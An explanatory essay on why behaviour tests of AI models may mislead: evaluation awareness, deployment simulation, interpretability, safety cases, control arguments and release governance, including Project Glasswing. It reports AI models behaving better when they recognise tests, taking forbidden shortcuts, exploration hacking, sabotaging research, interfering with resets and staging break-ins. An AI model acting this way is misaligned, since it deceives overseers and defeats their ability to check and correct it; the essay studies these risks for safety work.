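*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that somebody is probably testing it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an early example from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus noticed an out-of-place statement during a retrieval task and remarked that it was probably a test. Such remarks have become common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for a later experimental model. AISI's *How AI systems are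 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) puts the rate for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 at 96 percent, counting every case in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Other developers' models recognise tests too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), describes increased signs of evaluation awareness. The firm Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being tested (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026).

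These rates come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. A high rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that suspects every conversation is a test can't use that suspicion to behave differently in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives both figures for GPT-5.2, which could evidently tell tests from real conversations. When researchers asked the model to sort conversations, it classified almost 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations.

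Researchers have run several experiments to test whether this knowledge changes what models do. When researchers at Apollo and OpenAI removed the passages in a model's written reasoning where it recognised a test, covert misbehaviour rose. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them, it fell. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* notes that the effect was only partial, for reasons the researchers do not fully understand.

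*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model. The task offered a tempting but forbidden shortcut, which the model took in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

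In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially when the stated purpose was right and worsened them substantially when it was wrong.

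These two findings are compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at the purpose of the test. Together they suggest that a model's behaviour depends more on what it thinks its examiners want than on whether it is aware of being tested. A model may behave unusually well if it thinks somebody is checking its honesty, or more recklessly than it would in real life if it thinks it is solving a harmless puzzle. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and the developer may not know which.

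### Selsam's argument

In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam argued in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that this problem will soon make good results in behaviour tests almost worthless. Selsam was an early developer of Lean and has spent almost five years at OpenAI, where he helped pioneer training models to reason step by step.

His argument starts with two premises. The first, based on observation, is that training gives models goals nobody intended, and that models often do extreme things to achieve them. His main evidence is that some agents sacrificed themselves in the Hugging Face attack. The second premise, based on logic, is that a system able to overpower humanity would have many new and undesirable ways to reach its goals. He concludes that nobody should be confident such a system would stay within its developers' intended limits once it realised that people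 could no longer constrain it.

Selsam thinks developers can't test this in advance. Models increasingly understand their circumstances, including the safety rules they work under and the software that runs them. If researchers stage a situation in which a model seems to have gained new power, he expects the model to recognise that it is staged and behave well. He also expects measures of alignment to improve like every other benchmark, because developers will train models to do well on them. He concludes that we "may already be at the highest capability level" at which we should trust such evidence.

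Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the argument more precise:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if safe) / P(pass, if unsafe)

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and a safe system always passes the test. If an unsafe system would pass 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 50 percent to about 83 percent. If an unsafe system would pass 95 percent of the time, a pass raises that probability only to about 51 percent. A thousand more tests of the same kind would add little if an unsafe system would pass them all for the same reason.

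Whether Selsam is right therefore depends on how often an unsafe system would pass. Tests still expose plenty of bad behaviour in present models, and the six that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in real use. Both findings would be strange if models had already learned to behave well whenever they were tested. A failed test is also still evidence that a system is unsafe, since a safe system would seldom fail it. But Selsam's claim is mainly about the next generations of models, and the change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is what he would expect.

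His first premise is weaker than he suggests, because the Hugging Face records show unintended habits, not a lasting goal that a model would hide until it had power. If few models ever develop such goals, most good behaviour in tests will be genuine, but behaviour tests alone cannot distinguish the dangerous models from the rest.

The argument is strongest for the catastrophe that matters most, an AI overpowering humanity. Researchers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to do this, so any test must use a fake one, and a system that knows more than its examiners would be well placed to recognise the fake. A spreadsheet task, by contrast, can be imitated so well that no model could detect the imitation.

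### More realistic tests

The most direct reply to Selsam is to make tests that models cannot distinguish from real use. OpenAI now does this by replaying real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it. It strips out identifying details, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. An AI grader then looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones.

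*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts from simulated deployment with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. The typical forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. Where the rate changed by at least that much from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

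The method also produced some large errors. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, partly because many rates had hardly changed. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix. Without those differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

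OpenAI has extended the method to agents, which is harder because an agent's actions affect files and websites. A second AI model imitates the responses of the agent's tools. In a test on sessions recorded inside the company, a program distinguished simulated sessions from real ones no better than chance. Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead of OpenAI's private ones, but the average error rises from a factor of 1.8 to 2.4.

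Replaying conversations works well for common faults in familiar uses. OpenAI does not expect it to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and at a billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day. Every test also begins with something a user has already asked an older model, so the method can't show how a beyond-human system will act in situations that only its new abilities make possible. It therefore weakens Selsam's argument about everyday misbehaviour but does little to address his main fear.

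### Evidence from real use

In real use there is no test for the model to recognise, and there are far more trials than any laboratory could run. If people used a model a billion times and saw no failures, and had missed none, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 3 in a billion for uses of that kind. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which should show which tests can be trusted.

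Jones and colleagues suggest extending their forecasting method to live traffic, though they did not test this. Developers would watch how close the model comes to a serious failure and estimate how much longer they could safely continue. This would help with distribution shift, since the sample would change as people's uses changed.

Most of this evidence arrives after release. A developer can gather some of it earlier from internal use or from a few partners, but those users may not resemble the public. A long clean record also covers only the powers the system has had so far. A model that has written a billion harmless emails has not faced the choice that Selsam worries about, and its record is little help in predicting what it would do.

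### A model's internal states

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that do not depend on its outward behaviour. In the clearest example, researchers found and suppressed the internal signal that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise tests, according to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, a secondary account. The share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested fell from about 80 percent to between 0 and 40 percent, depending on the method. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 percent.

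A developer who had seen only the ordinary test would have recorded a perfect score, so the experiment shows that internal methods can reveal misbehaviour that outward behaviour hides. That misbehaviour was still fairly rare, and some of the increase could be a side effect, because suppressing a signal may also disturb other parts of a model. Finding the signal for "this is a test" is also much easier than finding out what a model would do with great power, because researchers can collect thousands of examples of tests but none of a model with great power.

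Outsiders usually can't do this kind of work because they can question a model but can't inspect its internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, since more capable models will probably be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. A model's written reasoning is easier to study than its internal activity, and IAPS wants policymakers to ensure that this reasoning stays readable. However, AISI reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, so the reasoning may not stay readable.

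### Training histories

Developers can also examine how a model came to behave as it does. They can compare versions from different stages of training, including early ones that were worse at recognising tests, and check which actions were rewarded. If the records show that training rewarded cheating, a later improvement in the model's test scores may be misleading, because the model may have learned to avoid cheating only when it recognises a test.

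OpenAI's training records helped explain the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the attack, which arose much earlier. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

So far, training histories have been more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them, since OpenAI understood its records only after the attack. An AI can also have an unintended goal even if its training history shows no problems, as the CoinRun agent did.

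Outside evaluators are only beginning to test what closer access can add. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 13, 2026), the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices. They will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward gaming.

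## What evidence and controls should come before release?

Test results, training records and a model's internal states each give a developer partial evidence for releasing a system. A *safety case* combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety frameworks.

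### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon". The developer splits it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Here, the smaller claims might be that a filter blocks dangerous requests and that nobody can run the model without the filter. The evidence for the first could be that specialists spent a month trying to get past the filter and failed. If a reviewer notices that the specialists wrote only in English, the developer knows that the first claim needs more evidence.

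*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for arguing that an AI system is safe to put into use. The developer describes the whole system, including the monitoring software and the staff who respond to alarms, and says where and for how long it will run. The developer then lists the outcomes it must prevent. For each outcome, it argues that no single part of the system is likely to cause it and that the parts are unlikely to cause it together.

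A safety case can become paperwork that confirms a decision the company has already made, which engineers call "paper safety". Clymer and colleagues therefore want outside experts to write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. These objections don't settle the question for AI. A developer usually wants to release its product, so somebody else should look for the flaw in its argument.

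Feakins and colleagues' stronger objection is that most of AI researchers' published examples of the method start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because nobody has found a serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one step in showing this. The Hugging Face attack supports their point, because OpenAI traced much of the agents' behaviour to what it had rewarded in training.

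### Unable, contained or trustworthy?

Clymer and colleagues compare a dangerous AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, or because he doesn't steal. These reasons correspond to three types of argument that an AI is safe, based on inability, control and trustworthiness.

To argue *inability*, meaning that the system can't cause a catastrophe, specialists list the ways it might cause one and design harmless tasks that require the same skills. They then train the model on human demonstrations of those tasks. If the model still fails at them and at easier versions, the developer has some margin for error.

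The argument that a system is unable to cause harm usually fails at once in the field where the system surpasses every expert. A system better than anyone at breaking into computers can break into them. The argument may still work for other fields, since a superb mathematician need not know how to grow a virus. But demonstrations teach a model only the methods that people know, and a beyond-human system might succeed by a different one. Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to fail well before AI generally surpasses humans. They think a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities.

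In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm but claims that safeguards would stop it. The developer assumes that some copies of the model, and some users, will try the most effective attack available to them. A "red team" of specialists then tries to get past the safeguards. If they can't, the developer argues that the model can't either.

This reasoning requires the red team to be at least as good at attacking as the model. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) concludes that such claims become hard to justify once a system is comparable to human experts. But some safeguards depend less on outwitting the system. If a model can send only formal proofs to a correct proof checker, for example, being persuasive doesn't help it. Control therefore remains plausible for systems that surpass humans if their outputs are very narrow, but it weakens as people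 let the system talk to them, run code or use the internet.

*Trustworthiness* is the only one of these arguments that doesn't require the system to be weaker than something else. It is also the hardest to support, because a developer has to rule out rare failures, distribution shift and good behaviour that lasts only while somebody is watching. The developer could try to show that the model isn't pretending, or use its internal states to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues think either approach will probably need fundamental research advances.

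They add a last resort, *deference*, in which people accept an AI adviser's judgment that another system is safe. The adviser would first need its own trustworthiness argument, so deference doesn't remove the difficulty.

### A published sketch and its missing steps

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how one might argue that a system slightly better than people at AI research is trustworthy. The paper considers the danger that the system sabotages its developer's research, for example by faking results.

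The system works inside the company as two copies. One answers researchers' questions but can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre. The developer has trained the system through debate, in which two copies argue and a judge rewards the winner. It must defend four claims:

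1. Training has continued until neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Debaters who play this well give correct answers in all but a small share of cases, ε.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from drifting upwards.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The fourth claim explains why the setting matters so much. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. If successful sabotage takes ten bad actions, the chance of at least ten in one run is about one in nine million. If a single bad action is enough, the chance is about 63 percent. Buhl and colleagues call a setting "low-stakes" when

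ρ × k is small compared with the total value at stake

Here ρ is the most damage any one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before its next round of training. Frequent retraining helps only if no single decision is disastrous.

Several steps are unproven. For the first claim, the developer must rule out "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never point out a certain kind of flaw, so people would never learn that it could. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding anything back. But they say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

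The second claim needs human judgements without systematic errors, and an AI that imitates those judgements faithfully, since people can't judge every debate. It also needs questions that step-by-step argument can settle, but an experienced researcher may know that a project is promising without being able to prove it. The debate method that Buhl and colleagues were waiting for has since appeared, but its proof covers only stable arguments.

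The fourth claim fails if bad actions are coordinated. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop bad actions from adding up across runs, but the system might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because they would reason alike.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They also doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems could ever count as low-stakes. A public release is much further from meeting their conditions than an offline data centre is, because one harmful answer may be enough to cause serious damage and nobody can reset the outside world. The sketch is still useful because it turns a general worry about trusting AI into specific problems researchers can work on.

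### How low should the risk be?

A safety case also needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

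AI developers often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a company might decide to strengthen its security once a model can give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. The company then knows when to act, but not how likely anyone is to be hurt. That also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what else they would need, and whether anybody would stop them.

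Many developers also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a baseline such as a rival's existing product. This is reasonable up to a point, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But each release can become the baseline for the next, so small increases compound. If each release adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers also use different baselines, with some comparing a model with human performance, some with their own last model and some with their competitors' models.

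Adopting aviation's number would not solve this, partly because the units differ. If people use a model a billion times a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per use means an average of one catastrophe a day. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a stated period of use. If developers released 100 systems a year, each exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 percent.

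Test flights alone couldn't show that an aircraft meets aviation's safety standard, because the 3/n rule would require three billion flight-hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers can instead calculate the risk from parts they understand. If either of two independent systems can land the plane, and each fails in 1 of every 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. An AI developer can't multiply the failure rates of two copies of a model this way, because the copies share the same faults. Two different models may also share faults if they learned from similar data.

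A strict loss of control over an AI could affect everyone alive, far more people than a plane crash. Even a 0.1 percent chance of an outcome that killed eight billion people would mean eight million expected deaths. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend setting lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators already do.

That principle applies to AI, even though the specific numbers don't. A developer should say which harm it means, how likely that harm is, and over what period or number of uses. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the developer can't claim to have met a one-in-a-million limit. It may still be able to limit the damage a failure could do, which is often easier than proving that the failure is rare.

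### Controls for different dangers

A *gate before internal use* addresses malfunctions that happen before the public has access. The break-ins of 2026 showed why a test's isolation needs checking before the test begins. The gate should also apply when a company decides to let a model write its software or run its experiments, because a bad model could then affect the development of later ones. One way to pass the gate is to use Buhl and colleagues' data centre, which has an offline setting, a fixed running time and a reset.

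*Limits on tools and permissions* reduce the harm that can result from a malfunction or from outsiders tricking an agent. They should work regardless of what the model writes. Srivastava gives the example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. An instruction not to exceed a certain amount works only if the agent obeys it, but a check on the company's server rejects larger refunds either way. Permissions also need checking in combination, because an agent that can read private files may be harmless until it can also send email.

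A sensible starting point is to let a system that surpasses human knowledge propose actions, but have only people or proven software carry them out. For example, a chemistry system could design a molecule without being able to order the ingredients. This restriction makes the system slower and less useful, and it gives little protection if people approve proposals they don't understand.

*Staged release* addresses misuse and distribution shift, because each new group of users tries things that earlier users did not. Larger steps risk more failures. If a stage ends after n uses without a failure, the 3/n bound still allows about 30 failures in a next stage ten times as large, and about 3,000 in one a thousand times as large. The developer should write down the conditions for moving on before a stage begins, since it will be harder to stop once customers are waiting.

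*Monitoring in use* is meant to catch misuse and the faults that tests missed. Srivastava warns of approvals that reviewers treat as a formality and of monitors that nobody is responsible for. He proposes that developers count a safeguard as evidence only after showing that it works under a realistic failure. Developers could test a monitor by secretly planting harmful actions and measuring how many it catches and how fast somebody responds. A monitor may not detect a harmful idea that is new to people, so it should also track effects that people understand, such as money spent or outside computers contacted.

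*The ability to withdraw a model* limits the damage from a fault discovered after release. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether the safety case still holds, and regulators to revoke approval when it doesn't. People also need to practice withdrawing the model and have a replacement ready, or they will hesitate to switch it off in an emergency.

Most of the other controls depend on *security of the weights*, because someone who steals the model can run it without the filter, the monitor or the limits. Security also guards against a system copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control. Clymer and colleagues add that a model that was safe at release may become dangerous later, because programmers keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. They argue that the developer can respond only if it still holds all the copies.

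*Time for outsiders to prepare* addresses discoveries made before defences against them are ready. A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use the system first or warning them about what it can do. This helps only if defenders have the staff and money to use the extra time.

### Systems that keep learning

All these controls depend on people using the same system the developer tested. A system that learns continuously, as Silver and Sutton propose, will differ from the tested version soon after release. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that can't help with a biological weapon when it is tested. After learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, it works out the steps it was missing, though none of the professors meant to teach it anything dangerous.

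Buhl and colleagues rely on continued learning to keep their system honest, since new training can correct it as its work changes. They acknowledge that the same training may give the system new abilities that let it succeed at sabotage with fewer bad actions. A developer who counts continued learning as a safeguard therefore also has to count it as a risk.

The simplest solution is to let the system keep learning in a contained setting while customers use a fixed copy. The developer would test each new copy before it replaced the old one, as software companies do with updates. Customers would lose some of the benefit, because their copy couldn't learn from its mistakes between updates. But people would know that the test evidence applied to the copy in use.

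If the released system itself must learn, its approval should expire. Clymer and colleagues compare this to renewing certificates in other industries. A fixed expiry date is not enough, because a system could learn very little in one month and a great deal in the next. The system should also be retested after a set amount of learning, a new tool or a sudden gain in ability. Srivastava's approach of cancelling only the affected results saves work, but it assumes that people know which results a change affects. Teaching an AI chemistry might change its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to chemistry.

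If a thousand companies each have an agent that learns from their staff, they will soon have a thousand different systems, and the developer will learn little about the others by testing one. The developer could let the agents learn facts and preferences while keeping the underlying model fixed, or test a random sample and recall every agent if one fails. It should also store earlier versions so that it can undo a harmful change without first understanding it.

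### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these controls at once. Control arguments then fail because anyone can remove the safeguards, and trustworthiness arguments fail because further training can change the model's behavior.

The remaining argument is inability, which Clymer and colleagues define as one that would hold even if the developer published the weights and removed all restrictions. For an open release, the developer should therefore test the model after training it to do harm, giving it good tools and many attempts. The developer should also leave a margin for better future tools, since it can't respond to them after release.

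A beyond-human system can pass this test if its special skill isn't dangerous. A model that surpasses everyone at proving theorems about prime numbers might be fit for open release, though the cryptography results of 2026 show that mathematics isn't always harmless. If a model surpasses every expert in virology or computer security, there is no remaining argument that it is safe to publish, unless society's defences have improved enough that its abilities no longer matter. A developer can sometimes wait for that improvement by first offering the model through its own computers, learning from how people use it, and publishing the weights later.

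### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in 2026. On April 7 it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding software flaws. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to the software's developers) in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

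Under Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used the model to search their own software. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) describes it as belonging to the same class of models. In October, Anthropic merged its special access for defenders into three tiers, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

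Large organisations used the delay well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as a comparable search with an older Claude model had found. The internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the limit on progress had become checking, reporting and fixing flaws, rather than finding them.

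That limit was tightest in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reports that by May 22, Anthropic had confirmed 1,726 flaws in such software and maintainers had fixed 97. About 94 percent of the confirmed flaws therefore had no known fix less than three weeks before the public release.

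Later figures are in dispute, mostly because people count different things. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard and a detailed public list, or ledger, and both gave these totals on November 2:

| What is counted | Number | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it |
| Reviewed candidates | 6,376 | Outside security firms judged 94.2 percent of these valid |
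| Reported flaws | 5,087 | Flaws that Anthropic has reported to 680 open-source projects |
| Patched flaws | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | A part of the 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as suspicions that nobody has yet sorted. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the totals leave out what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Measured as 629 fixes out of 5,087 reported flaws, the fix rate is about 12 percent.

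VulnCheck also says that only 15 more fixes appeared between September and November, which matches the ledger. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same two months, from 421 to 629. The dashboard count is the better measure of what the programme achieved, because a published fix protects users even if nobody has updated the ledger.

Other criticisms are harder to answer. The 94.2 percent covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and it counts duplicates as valid. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent critical or high in severity and maintainers only 51.3 percent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*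 (Poireault, 2026) reported that of the 34 the maintainer had examined by November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which speeds up reporting but gives volunteers more to sort through.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. One would also expect a low figure if defenders had fixed the important flaws first, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

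Some critics doubt that the delay was necessary. The security specialist Bruce Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its results while withholding the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics see the company's warnings as a business strategy. These are good reasons for an independent comparison of the models, but Firefox is still safer for its users, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

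The delay therefore helped organisations with security teams a good deal, but helped volunteers much less. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day, and at that rate the remaining reported flaws would take almost four years to fix. Some of them may not need fixing, but the estimate suggests that paying people to check and repair software would have helped more than a few extra weeks of delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, which will make the shortage of people to do this work matter more.

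The limited release also addressed only misuse. It did nothing to prevent the break-ins by other Claude models during Anthropic's own tests, which involved no customers.

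## Who decides on a release today?

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public nine weeks later. No American law required it to ask anyone before doing either. In December 2026, the developer still usually decides, and outsiders contribute tests, advice or criticism. But the European Commission can restrict a model on the EU market, China reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public, and in June the US government used export controls to restrict a model three days after its launch.

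### Inside the companies

Companies often revise their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a model's ability in biology and chemistry, computer security, and improving AI itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

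A system that surpassed every expert in virology would probably belong at the Critical level, because people would want it for methods nobody had thought of. As written, OpenAI's own rules would apply to it long before any customer saw it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly requires a governance body inside the company to accept a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a "critical capability level". The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets thresholds, including one for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

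The people who sign off all work for the company or sit on its board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, and they answer to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, can appoint most of the board's members. Outside testers may supply evidence, but none of these frameworks gives an outsider a veto.

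It makes sense for the developer's staff to decide on a release because they know the model best, but they also have a commercial reason to approve it.

A developer can also loosen its rules in response to a rival's behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to reduce its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly say it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

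In version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place first. It now commits to delay only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

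Anthropic is right that one company's pause would not stop the others. But a company can nearly always find a rival that is ahead or close behind. If each leading developer's restraint depends on what the others do, all of them can lower their safeguards together without any of them breaking a promise.

### The release and withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5's path from test results to launch is a useful case because Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the model in public. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic could not argue that a model of this class was incapable of harm, so it relied on safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company offered the same underlying model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, whose safeguards limited its use for certain security tasks, while a smaller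 group got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department directed it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

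So the argument was about the one claim the release depended on, that users could not get around the filter. If Anthropic's complaint is accurate, even the developer did not have all the evidence against its own safeguard, and independent experts had even less.

The directive did not bar Anthropic from serving American citizens, but it covered foreigners living in the United States and, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer rather than try to separate customers by nationality. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies whose software called Fable 5 automatically might lose service even if all their staff were American.

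Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order did not stop Anthropic from releasing a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public in November. But the episode shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within days.

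### The June order and the 30-day review

Ten days before that directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. It was a change of direction for a president who had promised to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and linked the change to systems like Mythos that hunt for security flaws. The signed order is milder than that. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

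1. Government agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of secret government systems, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
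4. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that the operators of important systems get a head start on defence.

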